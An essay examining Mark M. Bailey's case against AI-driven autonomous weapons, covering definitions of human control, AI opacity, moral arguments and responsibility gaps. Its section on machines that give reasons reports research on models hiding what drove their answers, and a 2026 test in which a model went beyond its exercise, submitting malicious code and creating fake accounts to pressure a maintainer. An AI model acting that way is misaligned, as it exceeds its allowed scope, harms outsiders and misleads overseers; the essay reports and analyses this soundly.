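# Mark M. Bailey on autonomous weapons, accountability and human control

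## Bailey's work and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Mark M. Bailey is an American scholar of artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Bailey argues that AI whose decisions nobody can explain should not decide whom to kill, and that keeping a person "in or on the loop" as a check on the machine will not last as warfare speeds up. The argument concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have not agreed on a definition. Bailey's objection covers fewer weapons than the best-known official definitions do.

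Bailey came to the question from engineering and the Army. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an episode of the U.S. Army podcast The Convergence, Bailey described training as an engineer, doing a postdoc in physics, and starting out as an active-duty officer developing countermeasures against biological threats. Bailey then did intelligence work on the spread of such technologies. After active duty, Bailey became a data scientist at several intelligence agencies and grew interested in AI there. Bailey stayed in the Army Reserve, but volunteered in the interview that this service has not included combat, a relevant caveat because Bailey's case rests partly on what killing does to soldiers.

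Bailey's civilian post is at the National Intelligence University, which educates U.S. intelligence professionals. In 2023 Bailey chaired its department of cyber intelligence and data science and was a major in the Reserve. *Beyond the Sandbox*, a later column by Bailey in Homeland Security Today, gives the department's name as "AI, Cyber, Influence, and Data Science" and Bailey's rank as lieutenant colonel. The university has since joined National Defense University as the National Intelligence College. The transfer was approved on March 11, 2026, according to National Defense University's page for the college, and National Defense University (2026) announced that it would take effect on July 1. Neither source mentions Bailey, so Bailey's current title is uncertain.

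Bailey has made the case in texts of quite different kinds:

- A 2021 article in Homeland Security Today, a news site for security professionals, warned of AI failing in unforeseen ways and of what that could do to military command.
- A 2022 article by Bailey and Kilian returned to that warning; Kyle Kilian, an intelligence officer, had studied the control of AI at the university.
- An academic study by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used an expert survey to build scenarios of AI's future.
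- A policy paper of March 2023, Bailey's *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, addressed the U.S. intelligence agencies; it belongs to a university series called Research Shorts.
- An essay for general readers, Bailey's *Why humans can’t trust AI* (2023), came out in September in The Conversation, and Scientific American reprinted it in October as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*.
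- *Unknowable Minds: Philosophical Insights on AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) is a short philosophical book for readers who do not work on AI.
- The interviews of 2025 include the Army podcast and a video conversation, Closer To Truth's *Mark Bailey on Unknowable Minds*.

Only the study with Kilian and Ventura reports original data, and weapons are a minor topic in it. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate 47 possible conditions of AI development for likelihood and impact, then grouped the results into four scenarios. The Research Short carries a notice that it is not finished intelligence and that the opinions are the author's alone; the university intends the series to start conversations among intelligence officers. Ethan McGraw, an Air Force captain who reviewed the book *Unknowable Minds* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes six chapters that mix philosophical argument,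 case studies and thought experiments, with a fictional military AI named Titan Mind that appears throughout. He recommends the book warmly but finds some of its arguments speculative. The case against autonomous weapons therefore rests mainly on reasoning about the nature of AI, with very little evidence from trials of actual weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the sequence from spotting a target to firing at it. For example, a gun on a fixed mount outside a military base might have a camera and software that picks out people in the image.

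With a human *in the loop*, the software marks a figure and recommends a shot, but the gun fires only if an operator approves, so it does not fire if the operator is distracted or unsure. With a human *on the loop*, the gun fires by itself unless the operator, who is watching a screen, interrupts it, so it still fires if the operator is distracted. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody is supervising, or nobody has the means to step in.

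Kauffman (2025), reviewing *Unknowable Minds* for the Military Writers Society of America, reports that Bailey's book describes a person in the loop as a gatekeeper who must approve an action before the system takes it, and a person on the loop as a supervisor who can intervene. According to Kauffman, the book classes both arrangements as semi-autonomous and keeps "fully autonomous" for systems with no human intervention.

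Bailey uses these terms more loosely elsewhere. The Research Short treats the two as a single standard, a human "in (or on) the loop", which Bailey describes as ensuring that a person makes the final call. That is true of the gatekeeper but not quite true of the supervisor, who can only cancel a call the machine has already made, and only if there is time. In the Army interview, the phrase also covers an analyst who checks an AI system's work on large quantities of data, where no weapon is involved. This looseness does little harm by itself, but the difference between approving and cancelling becomes important in arguments about the machine's speed.

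### The official definitions

The Defense Department sets out U.S. policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that guides itself to a ship someone has chosen, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

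This differs from the vocabulary that Kauffman reports from the book. The gun with a supervisor at the screen counts as semi-autonomous in Bailey's terms but autonomous in the Pentagon's. Anyone comparing the two has to ask what the human can do, because the label alone will mislead.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons similarly. *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention." The ICRC explains that after a person activates the weapon, it triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of what to hit, such as a heat signature or the shape of a vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not choose the specific target,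 may not know what it will be, and does not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

Neither definition mentions AI. Under both, a weapon is autonomous if it completes the attack without a further human act, and a very simple machine can do that. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2022) accordingly calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Defense Department exempts mines from its directive by name, which would hardly be necessary if the definition clearly excluded them.

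### The coffee maker and the kill box

Bailey draws the line in a different place, between automated and autonomous systems. The Army interview illustrates automation with a coffee maker. If it is set for six in the morning, it brews at six unless the power goes out. It will not wait until seven on a guess that its owner wants to sleep in, or decide to make decaf instead. An autonomous system, as Bailey uses the word, can make its own decisions and has "a distribution of potential behaviors" rather than one.

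Bailey's military example is a gun aimed at a "kill box", an area in which a commander has cleared weapons to fire. The commander has ordered it to shoot anything that enters. Bailey regards this gun as automated, because "the AI itself isn't really making that decision". The gun fires when it detects something in the box, but the commander decided that anything there should be a target.

If someone switches on the same gun and leaves, and a man walks into the box an hour later, the gun fires at him with no further act by anyone. On the ICRC's definition the gun is an autonomous weapon, because "anything in this area" is a target profile, if about the crudest there could be, and the commander did not know who would come or when. The directive leaves slightly more room for argument, since one could say that the commander selected the target group in advance by drawing the box. That seems strained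 to me only in the sense that the commander chose a place and a condition rather than anyone in particular.

| Version of the gun | Under Directive 3000.09 | In Bailey's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a target, an operator approves each shot | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous, human in the loop |
| Software picks the target and fires, an operator can stop it | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous, human on the loop |
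| Software picks the target and fires, nobody supervises | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Gun fires at anything that enters the kill box, nobody supervises | Autonomous on the likelier reading | Automated |

The guns in the last two rows both fire unattended, and either could kill a passer-by, but only the one in the third row uses AI to judge who is a target. Bailey objects to that judgement, which The Convergence interview frames as a moral question about whether a machine should decide if a human lives or dies. In 2023, the Research Short had already described lethal autonomous weapons as "based on AI".

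The distinction can put a less harmful weapon in the class that Bailey opposes. Suppose the commander changes the order from "anything in the box" to "anyone in the box who is carrying a rifle". If the gun uses a neural network to tell a rifle from a rake, it joins that class, although it may well kill fewer farmers than before. Bailey can answer that the distinction marks who makes the decision, not how much harm a weapon does, and that a commander who orders a gun to shoot everything that moves has made a decision for which others can condemn the commander. That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it also means that calling a weapon "automated" doesn't make its use acceptable. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a kill-box gun cannot.

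Predictability, the other half of the distinction, can refer to a weapon's mechanism or to its results. The kill-box gun's mechanism is predictable, since it fires when something enters, but its results are unpredictable because they depend on who walks past. The ICRC's definition is built around this uncertainty about the world, while Bailey's concerns uncertainty about the machine, and a weapon can have either kind without the other.

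Automated systems can also be unsafe, as Bailey's own writing acknowledges. Bailey's Homeland Security Today column on power grids and transport, *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, contrasts older automation, which followed fixed rules (if demand spikes, open this circuit), with AI that acts on correlations its designers may not fully understand. This is the same distinction as in the coffee maker example. But the column also cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about automated systems whose workings pilots could not see. The flight software in those crashes followed fixed rules, and it pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

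Many systems fall between the coffee maker and the neural network. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire at a target by itself, using preset criteria such as speed and heading. It makes more distinctions than the kill-box gun does, but engineers can state the rules it applies. It therefore looks automated by Bailey's test, although it is autonomous under the directive's definition. Kilian and colleagues had earlier used a scheme better suited to such cases, a ranking of five kinds of "agent" taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The lowest is the simple-reflex agent, which reacts automatically to a change in its surroundings, much as the kill-box gun does. Higher-level agents pursue goals, weigh outcomes or learn, and the study places the risk of a machine pursuing the wrong goal at these levels.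 The ranking has no single point at which automation ends, so a rule that relied on Bailey's distinction would have to pick one.

Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) draw a similar boundary in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, separating conventional autonomous weapons from those that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They argue that the second group brings its own risks, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, and that existing frameworks fail to distinguish the two. They propose a definition based on how the system behaves. They differ from Bailey partly in terminology. They keep the older weapons in the autonomous class and treat the AI-powered ones as a subset, whereas Bailey would call a gun with a fixed trigger automated and reserve "autonomous" for machines that choose. Their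 version has the practical advantage of not requiring the ICRC or the Pentagon to give up its definition first.

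## Why Bailey thinks opaque AI should not decide to kill

Bailey makes two separate arguments against letting AI judge who is a target. The first is that if nobody can explain a machine's decisions, nobody should rely on it to decide who dies. The second is moral, and it would apply even to a machine that its engineers understood completely.

Opacity takes up most of Bailey's writing on the subject. The account of trust comes from the 2023 essay for general readers, and the later steps come from the Research Short and the interviews of 2025. Put together, they make this argument:

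1. People can trust a decision-maker only if they can predict what it will do and can expect it to act as it should.
2. A neural network with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) gives them neither assurance, because nobody can say why it produced a given output. This is the explainability problem.
3. If people cannot explain a system, they will find it hard to make it act as they intend and by their values. This is the alignment problem.
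4. If a system does not act as people intend, they will find it hard to stop or correct. This is the control problem.
5. AI of this kind should therefore not have the authority to kill.

In steps 3 and 4, Bailey too says "difficult" rather than "impossible". The conclusion therefore needs a further judgement. Bailey states it in The Convergence interview, arguing that when a wrong decision could have devastating results, such difficulty is reason enough not to let the machine decide.

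### What trust requires

In the 2023 essay, Bailey argues that people trust someone when they can predict that person's behaviour and expect the person to behave as people ought to. Bailey thinks people can trust one another in this way because they share the same experience of life and care how others see them. A driver who makes a terrible choice in an emergency can at least explain it afterwards in terms other people understand. Bailey argues that AI meets neither condition for trust, because its training data largely fix its picture of the world and other people's disapproval does not change it.

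These two complaints conflict slightly, because a machine with a fixed picture of the world ought to be easier to predict than a person with moods. Bailey's worry makes sense if the machine responds to the same image in the same way every time, but nobody knows in advance which new images it will treat as the same.

Stephen Downes replied to the essay on the blog Half an Hour with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans*, that keeps most of Bailey's text but replaces "AI" with "humans". Downes writes that human brains also have trillions of parameters, and that nobody can inspect them to find out why a person did something. A 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber makes the same point seriously, arguing that human minds are often opaque to each other and that people have no access to many of the processes in their own brains.

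Downes's parody shows that opacity alone does not rule out trust, since otherwise no commander could trust a sergeant. But Bailey had already argued in his essay that people can predict one another without seeing inside each other's minds, because they are the same kind of creature. The commander knows that the sergeant wants to live, can feel shame and understands what a white flag means. In the parody, Downes limits this shared experience to some humans, and he has a point, since soldiers have surprised their commanders with massacres. Bailey's argument still supports the weaker claim that opacity is more dangerous in a machine than in a person, because people have less other evidence of what a machine will do.

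### A line and a network

Bailey explains the second premise by starting with the simplest kind of statistical model, a straight line fitted to data. Suppose an engineer plots a drone's remaining battery charge against its minutes in the air and fits the line *charge = a + b × minutes*. The intercept, *a*, is the charge at take-off. The slope, *b*, is the change in charge per minute, which is negative because the battery drains. If the line predicts that the drone will come down after 40 minutes, the engineer can explain why and can see what would make the prediction wrong, such as a headwind that drains the battery faster.

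A neural network also fits a function to data. Training adjusts the parameters to make the network's predictions on its training examples as accurate as possible. But the function has many layers, each working on the outputs of the one before, and it may have billions of parameters instead of two. Engineers can read every parameter, but they cannot point to one that stands for "rifle" or "surrender" in the way that *b* stands for charge lost per minute.

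In 2023 Bailey called for more research on this and urged people to resolve the problem before human intervention became impossible. By 2025 Bailey was less hopeful, telling Hunt in the podcast episode *The Coming Collision of Consciousness and Technology* that the problem may not be solvable at all. A paper on Bailey's profile in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also disputes the common assumption that more data, computing power or better methods would remove AI's opacity. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives some mathematical support for pessimism, with a proof that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet four particular conditions at once. Bailey's objection to AI weapons could one day lapse if the problem is solvable, but is otherwise permanent.

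But premise 2 conflates opacity with unpredictability. A chess player who cannot explain any of a strong program's moves can still safely predict that it will win. Bailey needs a further reason to think that opaque machines will surprise people in ways that matter.

### The set of all optimizers

That reason comes from an idea that Bailey adapted, in the Research Short, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An optimizer is any system that drives towards particular outcomes out of all the possible ones, given its constraints and starting point. Human minds are optimizers, and so is natural selection, which drives species towards fitness but is not a mind. On a map of every possible optimizer, Einstein and the village idiot would sit almost on top of each other, even though people think of them as far apart, and AI systems would lie somewhere outside the human cluster. Predicting a machine's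 behaviour by asking what a person would do is therefore a mistake, which Bailey calls anthropomorphic bias.

This is a good argument against assuming that machines resemble people, but a weaker argument that they don't. A wide range of possible optimizers does not show where in that range a given machine falls, and engineers do not pick from it at random. They train language models on human writing and target-recognition software on pictures that people have labelled. In the Research Short, Bailey's evidence that machines are strange consists largely of two anecdotes about early systems: an image generator that produced a grotesque woman nobody had intended, and a chatbot that encouraged suicide during a test of its fitness for medical use.

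Bailey's book makes much of this argument through a fictional AI called Titan Mind. McGraw quotes a passage in which it faced a simulated attack and, "unburdened by historical precedents or human tendencies toward revenge, acted unpredictably." The story helps readers imagine a highly competent system without human motives, but it isn't evidence that real systems behave this way, because Bailey invented Titan Mind's behavior.

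McGraw's complaint about speculation concerns this part of the book. He suggests that scientifically minded readers may want more empirical support for the discussions of AI consciousness and of whether anyone can know a machine's intentions. Kauffman says the book's message is that it is impossible to know how advanced autonomous AI will make decisions, and that it is unlikely to decide as humans would. Put this simply, the two claims are in tension, because the second is itself a prediction about how the AI will decide.

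Requiring that decisions make sense to people also has a drawback, because a sound plan can look mad to competent officers. In *Alien Oracles*, an essay on military decisions with unexplainable AI, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a reader would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that all their training and experience suggests will fail. They give the example of Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, which Grant won. But Grant's superiors could question and dismiss him, and they knew what he wanted.

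### Machines that give reasons

In 2023 Bailey wrote that AI "can't rationalize its decision-making." Taken literally, this is out of date, because current language models give reasons when asked, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. But it is still unclear whether the reasons they state are the ones that cause their behaviour.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave a plausible account that left out what had changed the answer.

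A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

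The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. That answer is hard to reconcile with a belief that the targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

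The findings come from language models working on quizzes and computer networks, so they do not carry over directly to the software in a gun. But they let Bailey replace a false premise with a better one: a machine can give reasons, but its reasons are an unreliable guide to what it will do. Downes could answer that people also misreport their motives, and the parody describes human explanations as rationalisations. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, note that critics make the same charge against software that constructs explanations for opaque models after the fact. Still, an officer would disarm a soldier who called a certain kind of attack harmful and then kept carrying it out.

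### Can testing replace explanation?

People rely on many things they cannot explain, because those things have a good record. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends this kind of trust for AI in science. Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist can point to the plaques in one region of the brain, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her previous classifications. That seems to justify believing her, though nobody has traced how her own brain reached the diagnosis. Peters argues that trust in an opaque model could in principle be justified in the same way, with a second program to highlight what the model responded to.

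Military buyers assume that equipment that performed well in testing will perform the same way in similar conditions later. Bailey told the Army podcast that this assumption fails for AI. The Defense Department rates new technology on a scale from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Target-recognition software, for example, might do very well in clear weather but fail in fog, or when an enemy uses camouflage designed to fool it. Mechanical systems, by contrast, usually fail in ways that engineers can repeat and anticipate.

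The camouflage case is the most revealing because an enemy, unlike the radiologist's patients, will try to deceive the system. The enemy will study the weapon and look for whatever its testers missed. A good peacetime record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same record would be in a hospital.

Even so, this paper is noticeably softer than Bailey's other work. Browne and Bailey want the military to judge AI on five criteria:

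- its alignment with commanders' intentions
- "justified confidence" drawn from testing
- governance
- the quality of its data
- the readiness of the people who use it

They write that "unexplained intelligence is inherently untrustworthy", but they also allow leaders who know the downsides to waive the explainability requirement for a high-performing system. In one of their examples, an AI controls a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, and must observe no-strike zones. They ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable and answer that it depends partly on whether the system controls a lethal weapon.

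If enough testing can justify confidence in an opaque system, its opacity is a risk to weigh and doesn't by itself rule out using it. The two positions are partly compatible because Browne and Bailey limit their framework to narrow AI under human supervision, but this compatibility depends heavily on that supervision.

Other critics doubt that explanations are what military users need. Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explainability mainly helps designers and troubleshooters, and could harm users by giving them the impression that an explainable system is unlikely to err. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write the reasons into ordinary automation and do without opaque AI. Bailey could accept this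 argument, since weapons built that way would be the fixed-trigger weapons that Bailey calls automated. The argument is weaker where people can recognise a good reason but cannot write down a rule for it, as when they recognise that a man is trying to surrender.

### From alignment to control

Bailey told Hunt that alignment becomes much harder without explanation, because people who do not know how a system will do something can hardly ensure that it does what they want. In the same conversation, the philosopher Susan Schneider, who has written papers with Bailey, compared language models to a pit bull, which can turn out well or badly depending on how its owner raises it. Owners train dogs without being able to read their brains, so explanation would help with alignment but is not the only means of achieving it.

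The Research Short uses honeybees to illustrate *mesa-optimization*, in which one optimizer develops inside another and does not fully serve it. In a typical hive, the queen is the only fertile female and the workers are her daughters. Natural selection, the outer optimizer, favours this arrangement because it saves resources. But workers sometimes lay eggs of their own, which hatch into males that use up the hive's resources, and those workers have an incentive to protect their own offspring over the queen's. The hive settles into a less efficient state that is hard to reverse. Bailey argues that training can similarly produce an AI system that pursues a goal its programmers did not intend. According to McGraw, the book also uses bees to introduce the wider subject of emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that its parts do not reveal.

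AI safety researchers usually reserve the term for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Software that labels trucks in a picture does not obviously do that, so the bees are a better analogy for a system that plans missions than for one that recognises targets.

For a single weapon, the weakest step in Bailey's argument is the one from misalignment to loss of control. A drone that mistakes tractors for tanks is badly misaligned, but its operators can ground it once they notice. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) similarly notes that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even from AI attached to strategic weapons. Bailey's argument about control is more convincing for many fast systems that act on one another's outputs, because an error can spread before anyone finds its source.

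### The moral argument

Even if engineers solved all of this and built a machine that they could explain, predict and switch off, Bailey would still object to letting it decide whom to kill. He gives two reasons in The Convergence interview.

One of Bailey's reasons is human dignity. Following Immanuel Kant, he holds that human beings are valuable in themselves and that any moral system has to respect this. He argues that a machine should not decide whether a person lives because it cannot appreciate that person's humanity. But it is unclear what respect requires of the humans involved. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider the individuals who will die there, and neither does a commander who clears a gun to shoot anything in a kill box. If respect requires somebody to consider each victim, much ordinary warfare is also wrong. If it requires only that a human decide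 what sort of target to attack, a commander who sends out an AI weapon with a description of the enemy could claim to have done so.

Bailey's other reason is that a machine would not feel the psychological burden of killing. He thinks this burden holds back some of the brutality of war.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the psychology of soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Frightened, exhausted and vengeful people commit war crimes. Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, partly because a robot has no life to protect and can hold its fire while there is doubt. An essay in War Room (2024), the online journal of the U.S. Army War College, describes human limits similarly: "We tire, make mistakes, get emotional, and forget."

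Bailey counts on soldiers' guilt and compassion, while Arkin worries about their fear and rage. Soldiers feel all four, and which prevail is an empirical question. Bailey answers it with an impression he formed from knowing veterans. The same trait can easily support either side. Titan Mind's lack of any desire for revenge is unsettling in Bailey's story, but it is what Arkin would want.

Bailey's opacity argument is a better reply to Arkin. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any attack forbidden by explicit rules, which engineers can read. But a rule against shooting civilians works only if the weapon can identify civilians, and a modern weapon would probably do that with a neural network, which engineers can't read in the same way. If the network misclassifies a farmer as a fighter, the weapon will kill him even though it feels no anger.

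The Research Short predicts flatly that an AI weapon would be unable to discern combatants from noncombatants effectively. That was plausible in March 2023, but it could become false as the technology changes. It will probably hold longest where the distinction depends on intention, as when a wounded man could be reaching for a rifle or a bandage. Bailey also argued there that AI weapons put fewer soldiers in danger, which makes war politically easier and leads to longer conflicts. That may well be right, but it applies equally to cruise missiles and to drones with human pilots, so it is not an objection specifically to machines that choose their targets.

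### What Bailey would allow

Bailey does not want the military to give up AI. In the Army interview, Bailey recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as helping analysts sort large amounts of data while a person checks the results. This would also teach soldiers how the systems fail. Bailey adds that users must know enough about the subject to catch mistakes, just as a calculator is no use to someone who knows no arithmetic. Bailey told Hunt about constantly using ChatGPT to find ideas and sources for writing, and described the human as a filter who need not act on its suggestions.

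The test is therefore what happens if the machine is wrong and whether someone will catch the error first. Data analysis easily passes when it produces a reading list, but it is much less clear that it passes when it produces a list of suspected fighters that an air force is waiting to use.

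## Responsibility for machine decisions and the limits of human supervision

If an air force kills the wrong person because software put a name on a target list, the victim's family will want to know who is to blame. In the Research Short, Bailey explored that question using the example of a self-driving car. A child runs into the road, and the driver must either hit the child or crash and perhaps injure everyone in the car. A human driver can give reasons that a jury can understand and use to decide how much blame the driver deserves. If a neural network was driving, the jury can examine only a large set of parameters, which do not explain the decision.

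Bailey adds that the human driver has a motive, presumably to minimise injury, as well as the ability to steer. The network has no separate motive, because its learned parameters alone determine its behaviour. Bailey concludes that the network is not a moral agent, so the jury cannot sensibly blame the car either.

Few philosophers would object to that conclusion about today's machines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes as the standard view, though one under pressure. But a rifle has no motive either, and courts readily blame the person who fired it. A responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible, arises only if the people behind the machine have also lost enough control to excuse them.

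Courts do not always need to know why a machine acted as it did to hold someone responsible. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The criminal case depended much more on whether the driver was watching the road than on why the software failed to brake. A person supervising a weapon "on the loop", able to intervene, could be held responsible in a similar way.

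Bailey does not set out a theory of who should answer for a machine's decisions in the Research Short, the 2023 essay or the interviews, and neither McGraw nor Kauffman mentions one in reviewing the book. Bailey's column in Homeland Security Today recommends logs, audits and after-action reviews, and says that after a failure people should ask "how do we prevent the same blind spot from recurring?" That is sensible advice for a power company, but it does not settle who should answer to the family. Bailey comes closest to a theory in a remark about the kill box, which places the moral weight on the commander who decided that anything inside was a target. If responsibility follows the decision in this way, handing the decision to software also hands it a responsibility it cannot bear.

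### Programmer, commander, machine

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for learning machines, because their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter after leaving the factory. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

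This applies most directly to machines that keep learning in use. If a network stays fixed after training, engineers can test it before deployment, so the responsibility gap for a weapon of that kind has to come from opacity. The engineers know how often it failed in their tests, but they cannot list the situations in which it will fail next.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow first considered whether that could be the programmer. If the programmer warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the military accepted that risk. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less the programmer controls it, much as parents lose control of a child who has left home.

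Although officers already answer for shells that go astray, Sparrow argued that it is unfair to blame a commander for the choices of a weapon that really picks its own targets, because the commander's orders do not determine whom it kills. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who can act without an adult's control but are not fully answerable for what they do.

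This argument is weakest in its treatment of the commander, which Lukas Filler criticises in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026). He attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice." In his example, a naval captain is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently collides with another ship. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler argues that officers who authorise a weapon they cannot reliably understand in its setting are similarly culpable, because they disregard their duty to limit harm. If software trained in cities flags ordinary behaviour in a village as hostile, he blames the person who relied on its certification without considering where it would be used.

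Filler and Sparrow both condemn the use of a weapon that nobody understands. Sparrow's reason is that nobody would be responsible for its mistakes, while Filler condemns it because he thinks someone would be responsible. Bailey could accept either reason. The disagreement is about weapons that people partly understand through testing. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a tightly constrained and more precise AI weapon in favor of a less discriminating human process is not innocent, because that choice also leads to avoidable deaths.

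Responsibility for a risk is still different from responsibility for a death. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in 100 and human crews misidentify three. A commander reasonably chooses the weapon, and it destroys a farmer's truck. The commander must answer for the choice, but it was a good one, and nobody else did anything worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 paper by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller on this point. They suggest that people should not assume someone is responsible for every bad event, and that the fair distribution of risk may matter more.

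That seems right for rare errors, which already occur when a missile's guidance fails. It is much less comforting if an institution likes a system partly because it spreads the blame. MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military* reports Thomas Hellström's 2012 prediction that people will increasingly blame the weapon itself, because they want someone to blame for a killing and the machine is a convenient choice.

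The Pentagon officially rules that out. In 2026 a Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. The official also said that a human operator had always been in the loop, although Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) had pointed out that department policy has never required one.

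The statement does not specify how operators and their superiors should divide the responsibility, and some mistakes begin with someone else. NOTUS reports that U.S. forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The person who approved that strike may never have met the person who should have corrected the label. With trained models, the mistake can be even further removed from the strike. Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University quoted in Responsible Statecraft, describes a "temporal accountability collapse", in which a classification error enters during training, years before a strike, and by the time someone dies, it is hard to see the connection between the error and the death.

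Filler notes that AI systems can log the information they used and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people do. Such records would help investigators, but he distinguishes *traceability*, a record of how a system reached its output, from *accountability*, which requires a person to answer for the result. A perfect log could provide traceability without accountability if it showed that 12 people each made a small and forgivable mistake.

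### The argument from speed

Filler's captain had time to train her crew, but officers in a fast battle may have very little time to judge what their software recommends, and Bailey expects them to have less and less. Bailey told Hunt that militaries adopt AI to act faster, and that a human at each decision point slows everything down. A country that removes some of those people can act before rivals that keep them, which gives those rivals a reason to remove theirs. Bailey fears a "race to the bottom" to integrate AI fastest, without much concern for safety.

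Bailey's confidence that human supervision is unsustainable varies. In one passage, the Research Short says that keeping a human in or on the loop "may not be sustainable", and in another that the speed of AI makes it unsustainable. In *Losing the Loop*, published by National Defense University, Annett and Giordano leave open whether and how far humans can stay involved as AI becomes more autonomous.

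*Reentering the Loop*, a post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, supports Bailey's view of the incentives. It predicts that states will "surely" use autonomous AI if their survival depends on it. But their survival will not depend on it in every attack. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners who want to destroy a bridge may have days and gain little by removing a person from the decision.

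Militaries also have selfish reasons to avoid weapons that hit their own troops. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped update Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. But reliability against an enemy trying to deceive the system is much harder to measure in a trial than speed, so a buyer under pressure could easily overrate a fast system.

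Speed puts pressure on review. Suppose software proposes 20 attacks a minute and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each. One reviewer can check three a minute, which leaves 17 unchecked. With a human in the loop, those 17 wait, so the system slows to the reviewer's pace and 170 attacks are queued after ten minutes. With a human on the loop, the 17 go ahead. To check all 20 without a queue, the military would need seven reviewers, because each minute's proposals take 400 seconds to review.

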